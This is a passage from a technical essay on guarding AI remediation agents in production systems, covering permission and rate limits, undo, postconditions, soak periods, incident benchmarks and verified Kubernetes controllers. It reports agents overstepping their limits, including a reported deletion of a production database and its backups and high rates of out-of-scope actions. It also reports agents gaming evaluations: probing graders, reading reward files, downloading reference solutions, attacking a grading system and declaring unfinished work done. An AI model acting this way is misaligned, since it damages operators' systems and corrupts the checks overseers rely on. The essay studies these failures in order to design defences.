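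Both companies stopped the damage by switching automation off, so a remediation agent needs an off switch that works whatever the agent is doing. In *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, Walcer, Guliani and colleagues recommend preparing one before any risky change. Google once narrowly avoided a major outage because an engineer unplugged a desktop computer before a bad change could spread from it.

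### Limits for a remediation agent

An agent that repairs the checkout service could work under limits like these.

| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Permitted actions | The agent may restart the service, change its memory limit or restore an earlier version, and nothing else |
| Scope | It may change only the checkout service, and only two of the ten copies at a time |
| Rate | It may restart each copy at most once every 15 minutes |
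| Attempts | After three failed repairs it stops and calls an engineer |
| Writers | It must hold a lock that keeps other agents and scripts from changing the service |

A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones because it also excludes actions nobody thought of. But the list has to match what the agent's account can do. The Financial Times reported, according to The Standard, that AWS's coding agent Kiro interrupted a customer system for 13 hours in December 2025 after deciding to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon confirmed a brief interruption that month of one service, Cost Explorer, in one region. It blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and denied that AI was the cause. The Decoder reports that Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. Amazon did not confirm the deletion or the 13 hours in its reply, so the event is weak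 evidence about Kiro's judgment but better evidence about permissions, which Amazon itself says were wrong. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to production systems.

Google has enforced scope and rate limits through a central service since 2009. Before a program changes a machine, it sends the service the machine's identity and the kind of change, and the service returns yes or no with a reason. Perot and Schulman give sample rules. One allows at most 1 percent of a data centre's load balancers to be sent for decommissioning per hour. Another blocks any change that could affect web search if the search team's on-call engineer has recently received an alert. A third, which they call automatic braking, stops upgrades of a type of network switch if recent upgrades broke some of those switches. A brake of this kind might have stopped the disk-erasing program after its first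 site.

Rate limits also slow down good changes. At 1 percent an hour, a change takes 100 hours to reach every machine, which is too long for an urgent security fix. Perot and Schulman therefore let engineers override a rule for a limited time, after which the override expires by itself.

Limiting attempts matters because repeating an action can do harm. An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting the checkout's pool to 200 connections is idempotent, but adding 100 connections is not. Google used this idea in the software that prepared new clusters. Engineers paired each test with a fix that was meant to be idempotent, so that they could run it every 15 minutes. If a fix failed several times, the software stopped and notified someone. Google later judged the approach "deeply flawed". Some tests failed at random and some fixes weren't idempotent,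 so a false alarm could trigger a fix that left the cluster in an inconsistent state. If a test runs every 15 minutes and wrongly fails 1 percent of the time, it triggers about one unnecessary fix a day.

The rule of one writer at a time would have prevented the conflict over DynamoDB's address. But AWS ran three independent copies so that updates could continue if one failed. With a single lock, a program that hangs while holding it blocks every other repair. Designers can make the lock expire, but a slow program may then resume and finish its work without it. The system that receives the change should therefore reject anything based on an outdated state. For example, after a person approves a change to production data, LegalZoom's software rereads the current state just before applying the change and rejects the change if the state no longer matches what the proposal expected.

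### Agents that guess the target

A limit on scope helps less if the agent picks the wrong object within it. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what coding agents do when an instruction is vague. It used 69 routine operations tasks, such as restarting a development service or silencing a known alert, with 32 versions of each instruction. The versions of a task all had the same correct action, but differed in how clearly they stated it, how precisely they named the target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained system or a shared one. A program compared the system before and after each run to check whether the agent had changed the wrong object or done more than the task required.

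| Agent and model | Acted safely | Overstepped | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |

In the remaining runs, the agent refused, stopped at a plan or ended without a useful answer. Agents overstepped in 56 to 68 percent of the runs in which they acted. Asking questions reduced the number of mistakes but didn't make the remaining actions more accurate. Haiku asked often and DeepSeek-v4 almost never did, but they overstepped at about the same rate when they acted.

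Naming the target exactly made the largest difference. When the instruction did so, 67.9 percent of the agents' actions were safe, compared with 8.6 percent when it used a phrase such as "the old one" that fitted several objects. Agents were almost as likely to act when a mistake would spread (64.0 percent of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5 percent).

Agents exceeded the necessary scope most often in tasks on running services, the kind a remediation agent handles. They did so in 59.8 percent of runs that involved deployment and traffic and 77.2 percent of those that involved infrastructure and monitoring, compared with 37.6 percent or less in the other seven groups of tasks. A change to routing or alerting often affects more than the object the instruction names.

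These rates don't predict how often agents cause accidents. Ji and colleagues made most of the instructions vague on purpose, whereas an alert usually names a failing service, although the fault may be in another. Nobody could stop the agents, and two of the three models are small. But if agents act just as readily when the danger is greater, something outside the agent has to stop dangerous actions. The software around the model may also affect how often it asks before acting. The same OpenAI model asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, perhaps because Codex gives it an explicit way to ask.

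### Undoing a failed repair

Limits reduce the damage from a bad repair, and undo tries to remove it. *Undo for Operators* (Aaron Brown and David Patterson, 2003) describes an e-mail server with a general undo. The server logs what its users do, such as sending or deleting a message. After a bad change, the operator rewinds the server's stored data to an earlier time, makes a repair, and replays the users' actions. Without the replay, rewinding by a day would lose a day's mail. But a replay can contradict what people have already seen, for instance when a repaired filter deletes a message that somebody has read, so the server has to track these contradictions and compensate for them.

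Stratus, the agent that Chen and colleagues tested on AIOpsLab and ITBench, applies undo to an agent's own repairs. It groups commands into a transaction, a term from databases for a set of changes that takes effect as a whole or not at all. The rule that governs these transactions is called Transactional No-Regression. It depends on a measure of severity. Let *A* be the number of active alerts in state *s*, *V* the number of violated service-level agreements, which are promises such as a maximum response time, and *L* the number of unhealthy nodes, or machines. With positive weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃, the severity is

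μ(*s*) = *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*V* + *w*₃*L*

If the whole system is down, severity is infinite. Each repair then has three steps:

1. Stratus records the state before the repair.
2. It runs at most *K* commands, where *K* is 20.
3. It measures severity again. If severity is no higher than before, Stratus keeps the changes. Otherwise it undoes them all.

Stratus measures severity only at the end of a repair, so a repair can make things temporarily worse without being rejected. In one of the paper's examples, an upgrade stops a program, changes it and restarts it, and severity rises from 15 to 22 before falling to 11. Stratus keeps the upgrade, whereas a check after every command would have rejected it at 22. In another example, the new version is faulty, severity rises from 15 to 30, and Stratus restores the original state.

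Stratus undoes commands using a stack, a list from which it always takes the newest entry first. Each entry holds an object's state before a command changed it. If the agent raises a pool from 100 connections to 200 and then to 400, the entries are "was 100" and "was 200". Applying the newest first returns the pool to 200 and then to the original 100, while the opposite order would leave it at 200. Kubernetes makes undoing easier because it continually adjusts the cluster to match a stored description, so restoring the old description is often enough.

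Chen and colleagues tested how much retries and undo contributed by removing them. Each version used GPT-4o on the 13 AIOpsLab mitigation problems.

| Version | Problems solved | Success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries with undo | 9 | 69.2% | 812 seconds |
| One attempt only | 2 | 15.4% | 73 seconds |
| Retries without undo | 3 | 23.1% | 1,222 seconds |

Retrying without undoing the last attempt solved only one more problem than not retrying at all. Chen and colleagues explain that failed repairs made the system progressively harder to fix. The test covered thirteen problems and one old model, which is too little to establish the size of the effect, and a model that usually succeeds at the first attempt would gain less from undo. Undo also gives an agent more attempts at passing a weak check, and on ITBench the same undo-and-retry loop often ended with a restart.

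### A guarantee about measured severity

Chen and colleagues prove that severity never exceeds its starting value *b* between transactions. The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time, that undo restores the recorded state exactly, and that no transaction exceeds *K* commands. It proceeds by induction, showing that no step ends with higher severity than it began with. Reading logs doesn't change severity, a transaction that Stratus keeps leaves it no higher than before, and undoing a transaction returns it to its earlier value.

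The guarantee covers only what the severity formula counts. Suppose every weight is 1 and the checkout outage produces one alert and one violated agreement, for a severity of 2. If an agent deletes the alert, severity falls to 1 and Stratus keeps the change. Blocking this change requires the invariant that alert rules stay unchanged. Restarting the service lowers severity to 0, although the leak remains.

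Because the terms are added together, improvements in some can also offset an increase in another. If an agent clears three minor alerts but causes one new violation, severity falls from 3 to 1 and the violation stays. A stricter rule could require that no term increase.

Some good repairs raise severity. Suppose a program that reports on five broken services has stopped, and the agent restarts it. Five alerts fire, severity rises by 5, and Stratus undoes the repair, so the operators can no longer see the five failures.

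The proof also assumes that only the agents change the system, but live systems change by themselves. A spreading fault can push severity above *b* while the agent is still reading logs. A brief disturbance that begins during a transaction can cause Stratus to undo a correct repair. Customers also experience what happens inside a transaction, so they may be getting errors throughout the rise from 15 to 30 that Chen and colleagues call "hidden" because other agents don't see it. Twenty commands can take seconds or many minutes, so operators need a time limit too.

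### Actions without an undo

An agent can't take back an e-mail, a shipped parcel or a leaked password. Stratus rejects commands it can't reverse, or replaces them with ones it can. If the agent asks to delete a file, for example, Stratus moves the file to a backup volume. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss some destructive commands, and that exact undo is hard when a program keeps its own data or deals with outside systems. Even a restart can't be fully undone, because it loses any orders held only in memory.

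When an action can't be undone, an independent copy of the data can serve instead. Google describes automation that assumed a machine with an unused first disk had no storage set up and was safe to wipe. Engineers had deliberately left that disk unused on one large database cluster to make it faster, and a year later the automation erased all of the cluster's data. Google still had several up-to-date copies. Such copies must be kept where the agent can't change or delete them. Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 incident at the software company PocketOS, in which an agent assigned a task in a test environment reportedly deleted the company's production database and its backups.

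Sometimes a repair can't be undone and can only be compensated for, which is weaker. If a repair charges customers twice, the shop can refund them, but some may already have paid overdraft fees. A repair like this should need a stronger reason than a restart does. Walcer and colleagues draw the same lesson from a 2016 YouTube outage, when engineers tried a risky way of turning traffic away and started a cascading failure. They advise matching the risk of a mitigation to the severity of the outage.

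Even a reversible change may have no working undo when someone needs it. In a planned exercise, Google's engineers blocked access to one database out of a hundred and unexpectedly cut users off from important systems. They tried to reverse the change but couldn't, because nobody had tested the rollback procedure. They restored access within an hour using another method that they had already tested.

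Undoing a change also gets harder with time. If a team has released 30 changes since the faulty one, returning to the last good version removes all 30, including any security fixes. In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues expect this problem to grow at Google as AI writes more code. They propose switching off only the faulty feature, or having AI write a targeted fix.

### What companies let agents do alone

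Google's AI Operator is the first to respond to production alerts. It investigates, chooses a repair and explains its reasoning on a page where engineers can redirect it. It carries out repairs for minor incidents itself but needs an engineer's approval for critical operations. If it can't find the cause, it hands its notes to a person.

AI Operator can't change production systems directly. It sends each request to a separate control program, Actus, which offers a fixed catalogue of actions. Before acting, Actus does a dry run to predict the effect, confirms that the action concerns an open incident, and checks for other actions in progress. If the risk is unusually high, Actus sends the request to an engineer, even if the agent could normally proceed. A "Red Button" lets engineers pause every agent's actions at once. Like AgentSpec's rules, these checks are ordinary program code.

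The team behind Kiro gives its agent less freedom. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms through read-only accounts. In one case, the agent posted a diagnosis with evidence and a recommended next step less than 14 minutes after an alarm fired, and the engineer read it and decided what to do. Reading makes up 96.9 percent of the agent's tool calls, so the restriction does little to hinder diagnosis. In another workflow, which AWS describes on its developer blog, Kiro also writes the fix, but a developer has to approve the code before it reaches production.

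| Agent | What it does alone | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Operator | Investigates alerts and repairs minor incidents | Critical operations and unusually risky ones |
| The Kiro team's triage agent | Investigates and recommends a next step | What to do about the incident |
| Kiro in AWS's repair workflow | Writes a fix and submits it for review | Whether the fix goes into production |

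Approval helps only if the approver examines the request. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93 percent of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but someone who approves nearly everything can easily miss a harmful one. LegalZoom's stricter process requires someone other than the proposer to approve the change. The company accepts the delay for production data but notes that the rule is hard on a small on-call team.

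Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but not how often its repairs were right. After each repair, it waits for a set time and stops working on the incident if the alert has cleared. Restarting the leaking checkout service would probably pass every check in Actus, since the restart concerns an open incident and affects one service. Google also compares the agent's repairs with those of human experts, but an expert would probably have restarted the service too, and could still look for the leak the next morning.

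## Postconditions that test whether the repair worked and lasted

AI Operator can close the checkout incident after a restart because it only needs the alert to clear. A stricter agent would need a postcondition, which is a condition that must hold after an action for the action to count as successful. A postcondition defines what a repair must achieve, while invariants limit what it may damage. How useful a postcondition is depends on who chose it and how long they watched the system after the repair.

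### Hoare's triple

In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced a notation for proving programs correct. A Hoare triple has the form

{*P*} action {*Q*}

It means that if the precondition *P* holds before the action, and the action finishes, then the postcondition *Q* holds afterwards. Operators of a live service can rarely prove such a statement, so they measure *Q* instead. Here are two triples for the checkout service:

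- {the alert is firing} restart the service {the alert is clear}
- {the alert is firing} delete the alert rule {the alert is clear}

"The alert is clear" is true after both actions. It is a weak postcondition because many states satisfy it, including states in which nobody can pay. Adding "customers can pay" strengthens it and rules out the second action, and adding "the service no longer leaks connections" rules out the first.

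The precondition also matters, because an agent that confirms the failure just before acting is less likely to count a disturbance that ended on its own as a successful repair.

A triple doesn't cover an action that never finishes, and it describes the system only at the moment the action ends. Restarting the checkout service makes "customers can pay" true at that moment, but only for 50 minutes. A useful postcondition for a repair therefore has to cover a period of time.

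### Expected effects in Rainbow

Rainbow, a framework for self-adaptive systems from David Garlan, Shang-Wen Cheng and colleagues, builds a postcondition into each repair. Engineers write its repairs in a language that Cheng and Garlan (2012), in *Stitch*, describe. Each repair tactic has a condition under which it applies, an action, and an effect that the action should produce. Rainbow checks the effect after a settling time. A tactic for the checkout service might look like this:

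| Part of the tactic | Content |
|---|---|
| Condition | More than 5 percent of checkouts fail and fewer than 10 connections are free |
| Action | Restart the service |
| Expected effect | Fewer than 1 percent of checkouts fail and at least 90 connections are free |
| Settling time | 2 minutes |

The restart takes 30 seconds, so a check after 10 seconds would reject a restart that was about to work, and the agent might start a second repair before the first had finished. The term "settling time" comes from control engineering, and Cámara, Papadopoulos and colleagues list it among the properties that describe how a system behaves while it is still changing.

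A settling time is the wait before a measurement is meaningful, and a soak period is how long the measurements must then stay good. The tactic above has a settling time but no soak period, so it counts as successful after 2 minutes even though the leak remains. Rainbow lets engineers write a good postcondition, but they still have to work out what it should test.

An LLM agent could state an expected effect before each action in the same way. Suppose it restarts the service because it believes the memory is full, and predicts that free memory will rise. If customers can pay again but free memory hasn't changed, the agent has ended the failure and learned that its diagnosis was wrong. Without the prediction, it would probably have taken the recovery as confirmation of its diagnosis.

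### A postcondition for the checkout service

A strong postcondition for the checkout service has four parts.

| Requirement | Measurement | A false repair that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Real purchases succeed | The payment provider's count of charges returns to the usual number for that hour | Disabling the checkout |
| The data are intact | Every charge matches exactly one order | A restart that lost orders held in memory |
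| The defect is gone | After a spell of normal traffic, all 100 connections come back once current requests finish | A restart, or a larger pool |
| The result lasts | The first three still hold after another restart and a period of renewed load | A setting changed only in the running program |

The first row uses a count instead of a success rate because the rate can rise when affected users give up. The shop has to measure the leak before the restart test and again some time after it, because a restart refills the pool and erases evidence of a leak.

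### How long to watch

Suppose the shop restarts the leaking service and then checks for 10 minutes whether customers can pay. The check always passes, because the leak takes only 20 of the 100 connections in that time. At normal traffic, the leak takes 50 minutes to use up all the connections, so the soak period has to be longer than that.

Testing with more traffic can reveal a leak sooner. At ten times the usual traffic, if the leak grows in proportion, the service loses 20 connections a minute and the pool is empty within 5 minutes. But a leak in a job that runs once an hour wouldn't speed up. Heavy traffic can also make a working service fail the test. If customers normally use 12 connections at once, ten times the traffic needs about 120, and the pool runs out even after a programmer has fixed the bug.

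Another way to save time is to measure the error instead of waiting for the failure. After 10 minutes of normal traffic, the shop can stop sending new requests to one copy of the service, let current requests finish, and count that copy's free connections. A leaking copy has about 80 and a repaired one has 100. This works only if somebody knows to count connections. An agent can mitigate a failure without diagnosing it, but it needs a diagnosis to choose a short test of whether the fault is gone.

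Faults that strike at random need longer. If a fault strikes on average once every *T* minutes, independently of when it last struck, the chance that an unrepaired system passes a soak of *t* minutes is

*e*^(−*t*/*T*)

To reduce that chance to 5 percent, the soak has to last about three times *T*, which is three weeks for a fault that occurs once a week. Ten copies running in parallel would accumulate the same running time in about two days. For rarer faults, triggering the fault deliberately is more practical, for example by replaying the request that caused it.

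*Incident-Arena* combines a short soak with this kind of provocation. Its graders first stop the agent, so that it can't keep intervening to keep the service running, and then watch the service for 180 seconds. This period starts at the beginning of a complete traffic cycle, which prevents an agent from choosing a quiet moment to finish. The leaking checkout service would lose 6 connections in that time and pass. Only the benchmark's other tests, which restart the service or trigger the fault again, could catch the leak, and a restart alone would hide it.

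### What a strict check costs

The delay has little effect on customers if the repair stays in place during the soak. The shop can record the incident as mitigated after 2 minutes and as resolved after an hour. But if the agent holds a lock on the service for the whole soak, everyone else has to wait, and if it releases the lock, another change may make it harder to tell whether the repair worked.

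Load tests are riskier because a service that has just recovered from an overload may fall back into it under ten times the traffic. The shop can test one isolated copy with recorded purchases and a stand-in for the payment provider, so that no customer pays twice. This test doesn't show that real purchases succeed, so the shop also needs the provider's count.

Inspecting a damaged system can make it worse. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a damaged database whose latest changes survived only in a separate log file. In 13 of 18 combinations of agent and model, at least one attempt opened the database before copying the log. Opening the database can delete the log, along with the data needed for the recovery. A check that might change the evidence should run on a copy.

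A longer soak also makes the agent more likely to reject a good repair. Suppose unrelated disturbances hit the shop at random, on average once every two hours. The chance of at least one is 8 percent during a 10-minute soak and 34 percent during a 50-minute soak. If the agent treats every disturbance as proof that its repair failed, it will undo about a third of its good repairs with the 50-minute soak. The shop can reduce these false rejections by counting only failures that resemble the original, in which the pool runs out, and by repeating the soak after any other kind.

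### Testing the check

A check is also a program, so it can wrongly pass a false repair or fail a real one. It should pass the known fix and fail both known false repairs and runs where the agent does nothing. The table shows the results of three checks on four responses to the leak, each starting during an outage.

| Response | Alert is clear after 10 minutes | Customers can pay after 10 minutes | Four-part postcondition |
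|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Delete the alert rule | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Restart the service | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Fix the bug and restart | Passes | Passes | Passes |

All three checks give the same results on the first and last rows, since even "the alert is clear" passes the fix and fails inaction. Only the false repairs in the middle rows reveal which checks are weak, so a team should keep every false repair it discovers and run each new version of a check against it.

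*Incident-Arena* repeats the first and last tests in every experiment, which would reveal a check that had drifted since the tasks were written. Its researchers compared twelve other benchmarks and found none that stated both requirements for every task, though they note that a benchmark may apply them without saying so. For the middle rows, they had agents try to cheat on each task and fixed the loopholes the agents found.

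The test faults have to be real as well. *DiagDBench* (2026) used LLMs to generate database incidents and had an experienced database administrator review 600 candidates. Some were described as a full disk when nothing had filled it, or as failing logins when queries were only slow. An agent can appear to repair such a fault by doing nothing. *SRE-Marathon* adds a fault to its catalogue only after an injection has produced the intended failure and the system has recovered from it.

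A check can also fail to run, or run on the wrong thing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes whether the verifier ran properly on the intended version from whether its judgement is sound. If the shop's test purchase reaches an old copy of the checkout service, even a well-designed check will approve a repair it never tested. Missing evidence should therefore count as a failure. *Incident-Arena* follows this rule, and InfraBench gives an agent zero if it damages a system so badly that the check can't run.

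### What stronger checks find

Trying to reproduce the original failure is the most direct test of whether a defect is gone. *Executable Ground Truth*, by C and Yashwanth, describes TraceRoot, a benchmark in which an agent reads a service's logs and edits the faulty source file. A program then tries to reproduce the incident from end to end to check whether the patch prevents it. Three models with reasoning enabled fixed all five incidents, and three without it fixed one each. The weaker models failed mainly because they never finished, a case Hoare's triple does not cover. Five incidents are too few to rank models. Reproducing an incident also tests only one path through the program, so a patch that removes the failing feature might pass.

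InfraBench also tests what remains after the service works again. Its 12 tasks range from switching a server back on to repairing a storage cluster. Each of the 18 agent-model combinations attempted each task three times. Gao and colleagues sorted many of the checks into three kinds.

| Kind of check | Passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The service works and its data are consistent | 1,276 of 1,395 | 91.5% |
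| The repair survives a restart or reapplied settings | 131 of 162 | 80.9% |
| No leftovers of the incident or the repair remain | 189 of 486 | 38.9% |

The three kinds come from different mixes of tasks, so the drop doesn't measure how many working repairs later fail. All the cleanup checks come from two tasks. In one, based on a real incident at a university computing centre, a rebuilt server's identity no longer matched the central registry. Agents often restored the service but left a marker showing the incident as open, and only 1 of 54 cleanup checks passed. The leftover marker does less harm than some other failures in the same task, where agents trusted an "approved" status without checking the keys behind it and left the wrong identity in place.

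*Incident-Arena* gives a more direct estimate of what a second set of checks adds. According to its appendix, 2,129 trials passed the checks on live traffic, but 990 of these failed the checks on durability, scope or data. The appendix doesn't fully match the main text, but counting errors are unlikely to explain so many failures.

Requiring repairs to be safe makes a large difference to success rates in databases too. *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contains 106 scenarios on running PostgreSQL databases. A repair counts if the database measurably recovers or the fault is gone, and a "safe pass" also requires the agent to respect safety constraints. Over 848 automated runs, agents diagnosed the problem in 32.7 percent, repaired it in 19.6 percent and repaired it safely in 12.4 percent. If every safe pass is also a repair, more than a third of the repairs were unsafe. The best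 automated system safely repaired 17.9 percent of the scenarios. Human database administrators safely repaired 93.4 percent, so the standard is strict but achievable.

*SRE-Marathon* tests repairs while other faults keep occurring. It injects about 60 faults in an hour into one of three demonstration applications, with around six active at a time, and removes each fault after 4 to 12 minutes. The agent runs every two minutes. A repair counts only if the agent changes an affected service before the benchmark removes the fault, so the benchmark's own cleanup never counts. The fault's symptom check must also return to healthy and stay there or, if no symptom ever appeared, the faulty setting or code must be correct again.

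The ten methods tested almost never met this standard. None repaired more than 2.4 percent of faults, and the best repair rate belonged to a fixed set of rules without an LLM. The highest overall score, 41.3 out of 100, sounds better because most of it isn't for repair. For each fault, let *a*, *b* and *c* be 1 if the agent grouped the alerts correctly, located the cause and repaired it, and 0 otherwise. The score is 100 times the average of

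(*a* + *ab* + *abc*) / 3

and it halves if the agent attempts a forbidden operation. One method scored 25.6 without locating or repairing a single fault.

The short deadline explains some of the failures. In one run, Claude Code reached the right remedy after three failed attempts, but only two minutes before the benchmark removed the fault, which was too late for the remedy to take effect. The models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, are also weaker than the best ones now available. The deadline also limits the soak. In one successful repair, the service was healthy for only about two minutes before the benchmark removed the fault, so "stays there" is a modest requirement.

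*SRE-Marathon* also replays each schedule of faults with nobody intervening, and compares how many user requests fail or slow down. In 7 of 19 combinations of method and model, more requests failed or slowed down with the agent than without it. Some of these differences are small enough to be noise, but the largest was an increase of 50 percent. A company could make a similar comparison by leaving a few harmless incidents alone in a test environment.

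### Proving that a controller reaches its goal

A soak can show only that a repair has lasted so far, whereas a proof can cover every later moment if someone can describe the system and its surroundings mathematically. *Anvil* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presents such proofs for Kubernetes controllers, which are programs that repeatedly compare the cluster with a written description of its desired state and correct any difference.

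Repeating a correction doesn't help if the controller has a bug. One controller, for example, set up ZooKeeper by creating a network service, then a configuration, then the servers. It skipped the first two steps whenever the network service already existed. If it crashed after creating the service but before creating the configuration, the restarted controller went straight to the servers and never created the configuration, however often it ran.

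Testing finds many such bugs. Acto, a tool from 2023, gives a controller various desired states and checks whether the cluster reaches each one. Sieve, presented in *Automatic Reliability Testing For Cluster Management Controllers* (2022), distorts a controller's view of the cluster in ways the controller should tolerate, and compares the results with and without the distortion. It found 46 serious bugs in ten popular controllers. Sun and colleagues calculate that in 69 percent of the bugs these two tools had found, the controller never reached the desired state.

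Anvil lets developers prove that a controller has no bug of this kind. The property is called eventually stable reconciliation:

∀*d*. □(□desire(*d*) ⇒ ◇□match(*d*))

Here desire(*d*) means that *d* is the current description of the desired state, and match(*d*) means that the cluster matches *d*. The symbol □ means "now and at all later times", and ◇ means "now or at some later time". Once the description stops changing, the cluster must eventually match it and keep matching it. The operators ◇□ require the match to last, a requirement that a Hoare triple lacks.

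Sun and colleagues proved this for three controllers they wrote, which manage the message broker RabbitMQ, the logging service FluentBit and ZooKeeper. Each took about two and a half person-months. The ZooKeeper controller has 1,134 lines of working code and 8,352 lines of proof. In the process, they found bugs that testing had missed, including one in a widely used controller that had been through extensive fault injection.

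The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The mathematical model of Kubernetes, the network and the other controllers is accurate.
- The proof checker, the compiler and the operating system work correctly.
- Crashes and failed requests can happen any number of times, but eventually stop.
- Other controllers eventually stop making conflicting changes.
- Any component that remains able to act eventually does.

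The theorem sets no time limit, so a controller that took a year would satisfy it. Also, match(*d*) refers to records in the cluster's data store. For ZooKeeper, it requires the right objects to exist there with the right settings but doesn't require ZooKeeper to answer a request, so the proof can hold while a thread inside ZooKeeper hangs and users get errors. Testing also remains useful. When Sun and colleagues ran Acto on their verified controllers, 239 tests of the ZooKeeper controller found one bug.

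Most controllers have no such proof. FriendliAI's *Garen* (2026) examined 51 consistency bugs in Kubernetes controllers and found that many were still unresolved and that developers often rejected fixes that would slow the controller down or break compatibility. An agent that relies on a controller to complete its repair still has to check the result.

An LLM agent is much harder to verify than a controller. Developers can list every step a controller may take and prove properties of each one. An agent can issue any command its permissions allow, and its choice depends on the log text it has just read and on a model too large to analyse this way. A fixed program between the agent and the cluster is easier to verify. Sun and colleagues, for instance, proved that their RabbitMQ controller never reduces the number of servers. But a program that only blocks bad actions can't guarantee that the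 agent will ever find an action that works.

A compromise is to let the agent edit only the description *d* and leave the rest to a verified controller. This removes many ways to fail halfway through a repair, but it doesn't protect against a bad choice of *d*. If *d* specifies zero copies of the checkout service, the controller can easily reach that state and maintain it. The theorem's guarantee also applies only once *d* stops changing, so an agent that keeps editing *d* never gets the guarantee, and a limit on the number of attempts matters here too.

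### Whether agents should see the check

An agent needs to know what counts as finished, but a check it can read and run repeatedly becomes a target. Hiding too much can also cause problems. In *Incident-Arena*, the agents couldn't see the exact limits and often declared success too early. Claude Opus 5, the agent that attacked the grading system, was working on a version from which the researchers had accidentally omitted the submission requirements. Showing too much can lead to overfitting, as with the automatically revised patches that fitted the visible tests better than the withheld ones.

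Leaving a check out of the prompt is also not enough to hide it. InfraBench's agents never received the grading scripts, but they had full administrator rights. Among 16,511 recorded commands, Gao and colleagues found 22, from 8 of the 18 combinations, that probed the grading system. Most only listed directories or collected tests, but one agent ran the grading script and read the files containing its rewards, and another downloaded the published reference solution twice. The true number may be higher because the audit kept no complete record of what it had cleared.

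Agents should be shown the requirements but not the particular tests. The shop can tell its agent that purchases must return to their usual level, that no connections may go missing, and that the repair must survive a restart. It can also provide a practice check that the agent may run as often as it likes. A second check, on a machine the agent can't reach, uses different purchases and restarts the service at a different time. The incident can be closed only if this second check passes. Jarmak recommends the same separation, with an agent's own report able to mark an attempt as ready for checking but never as complete. One model in Jarmak's review submitted work in every trial but had solved the task in 44 percent of them.

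If repairs start to pass the practice check but fail the hidden one, the practice check has become too easy to satisfy and needs new tests. Explaining to the agent why a repair failed the hidden check reveals part of that check, so the shop should replace the revealed tests before relying on the check again.
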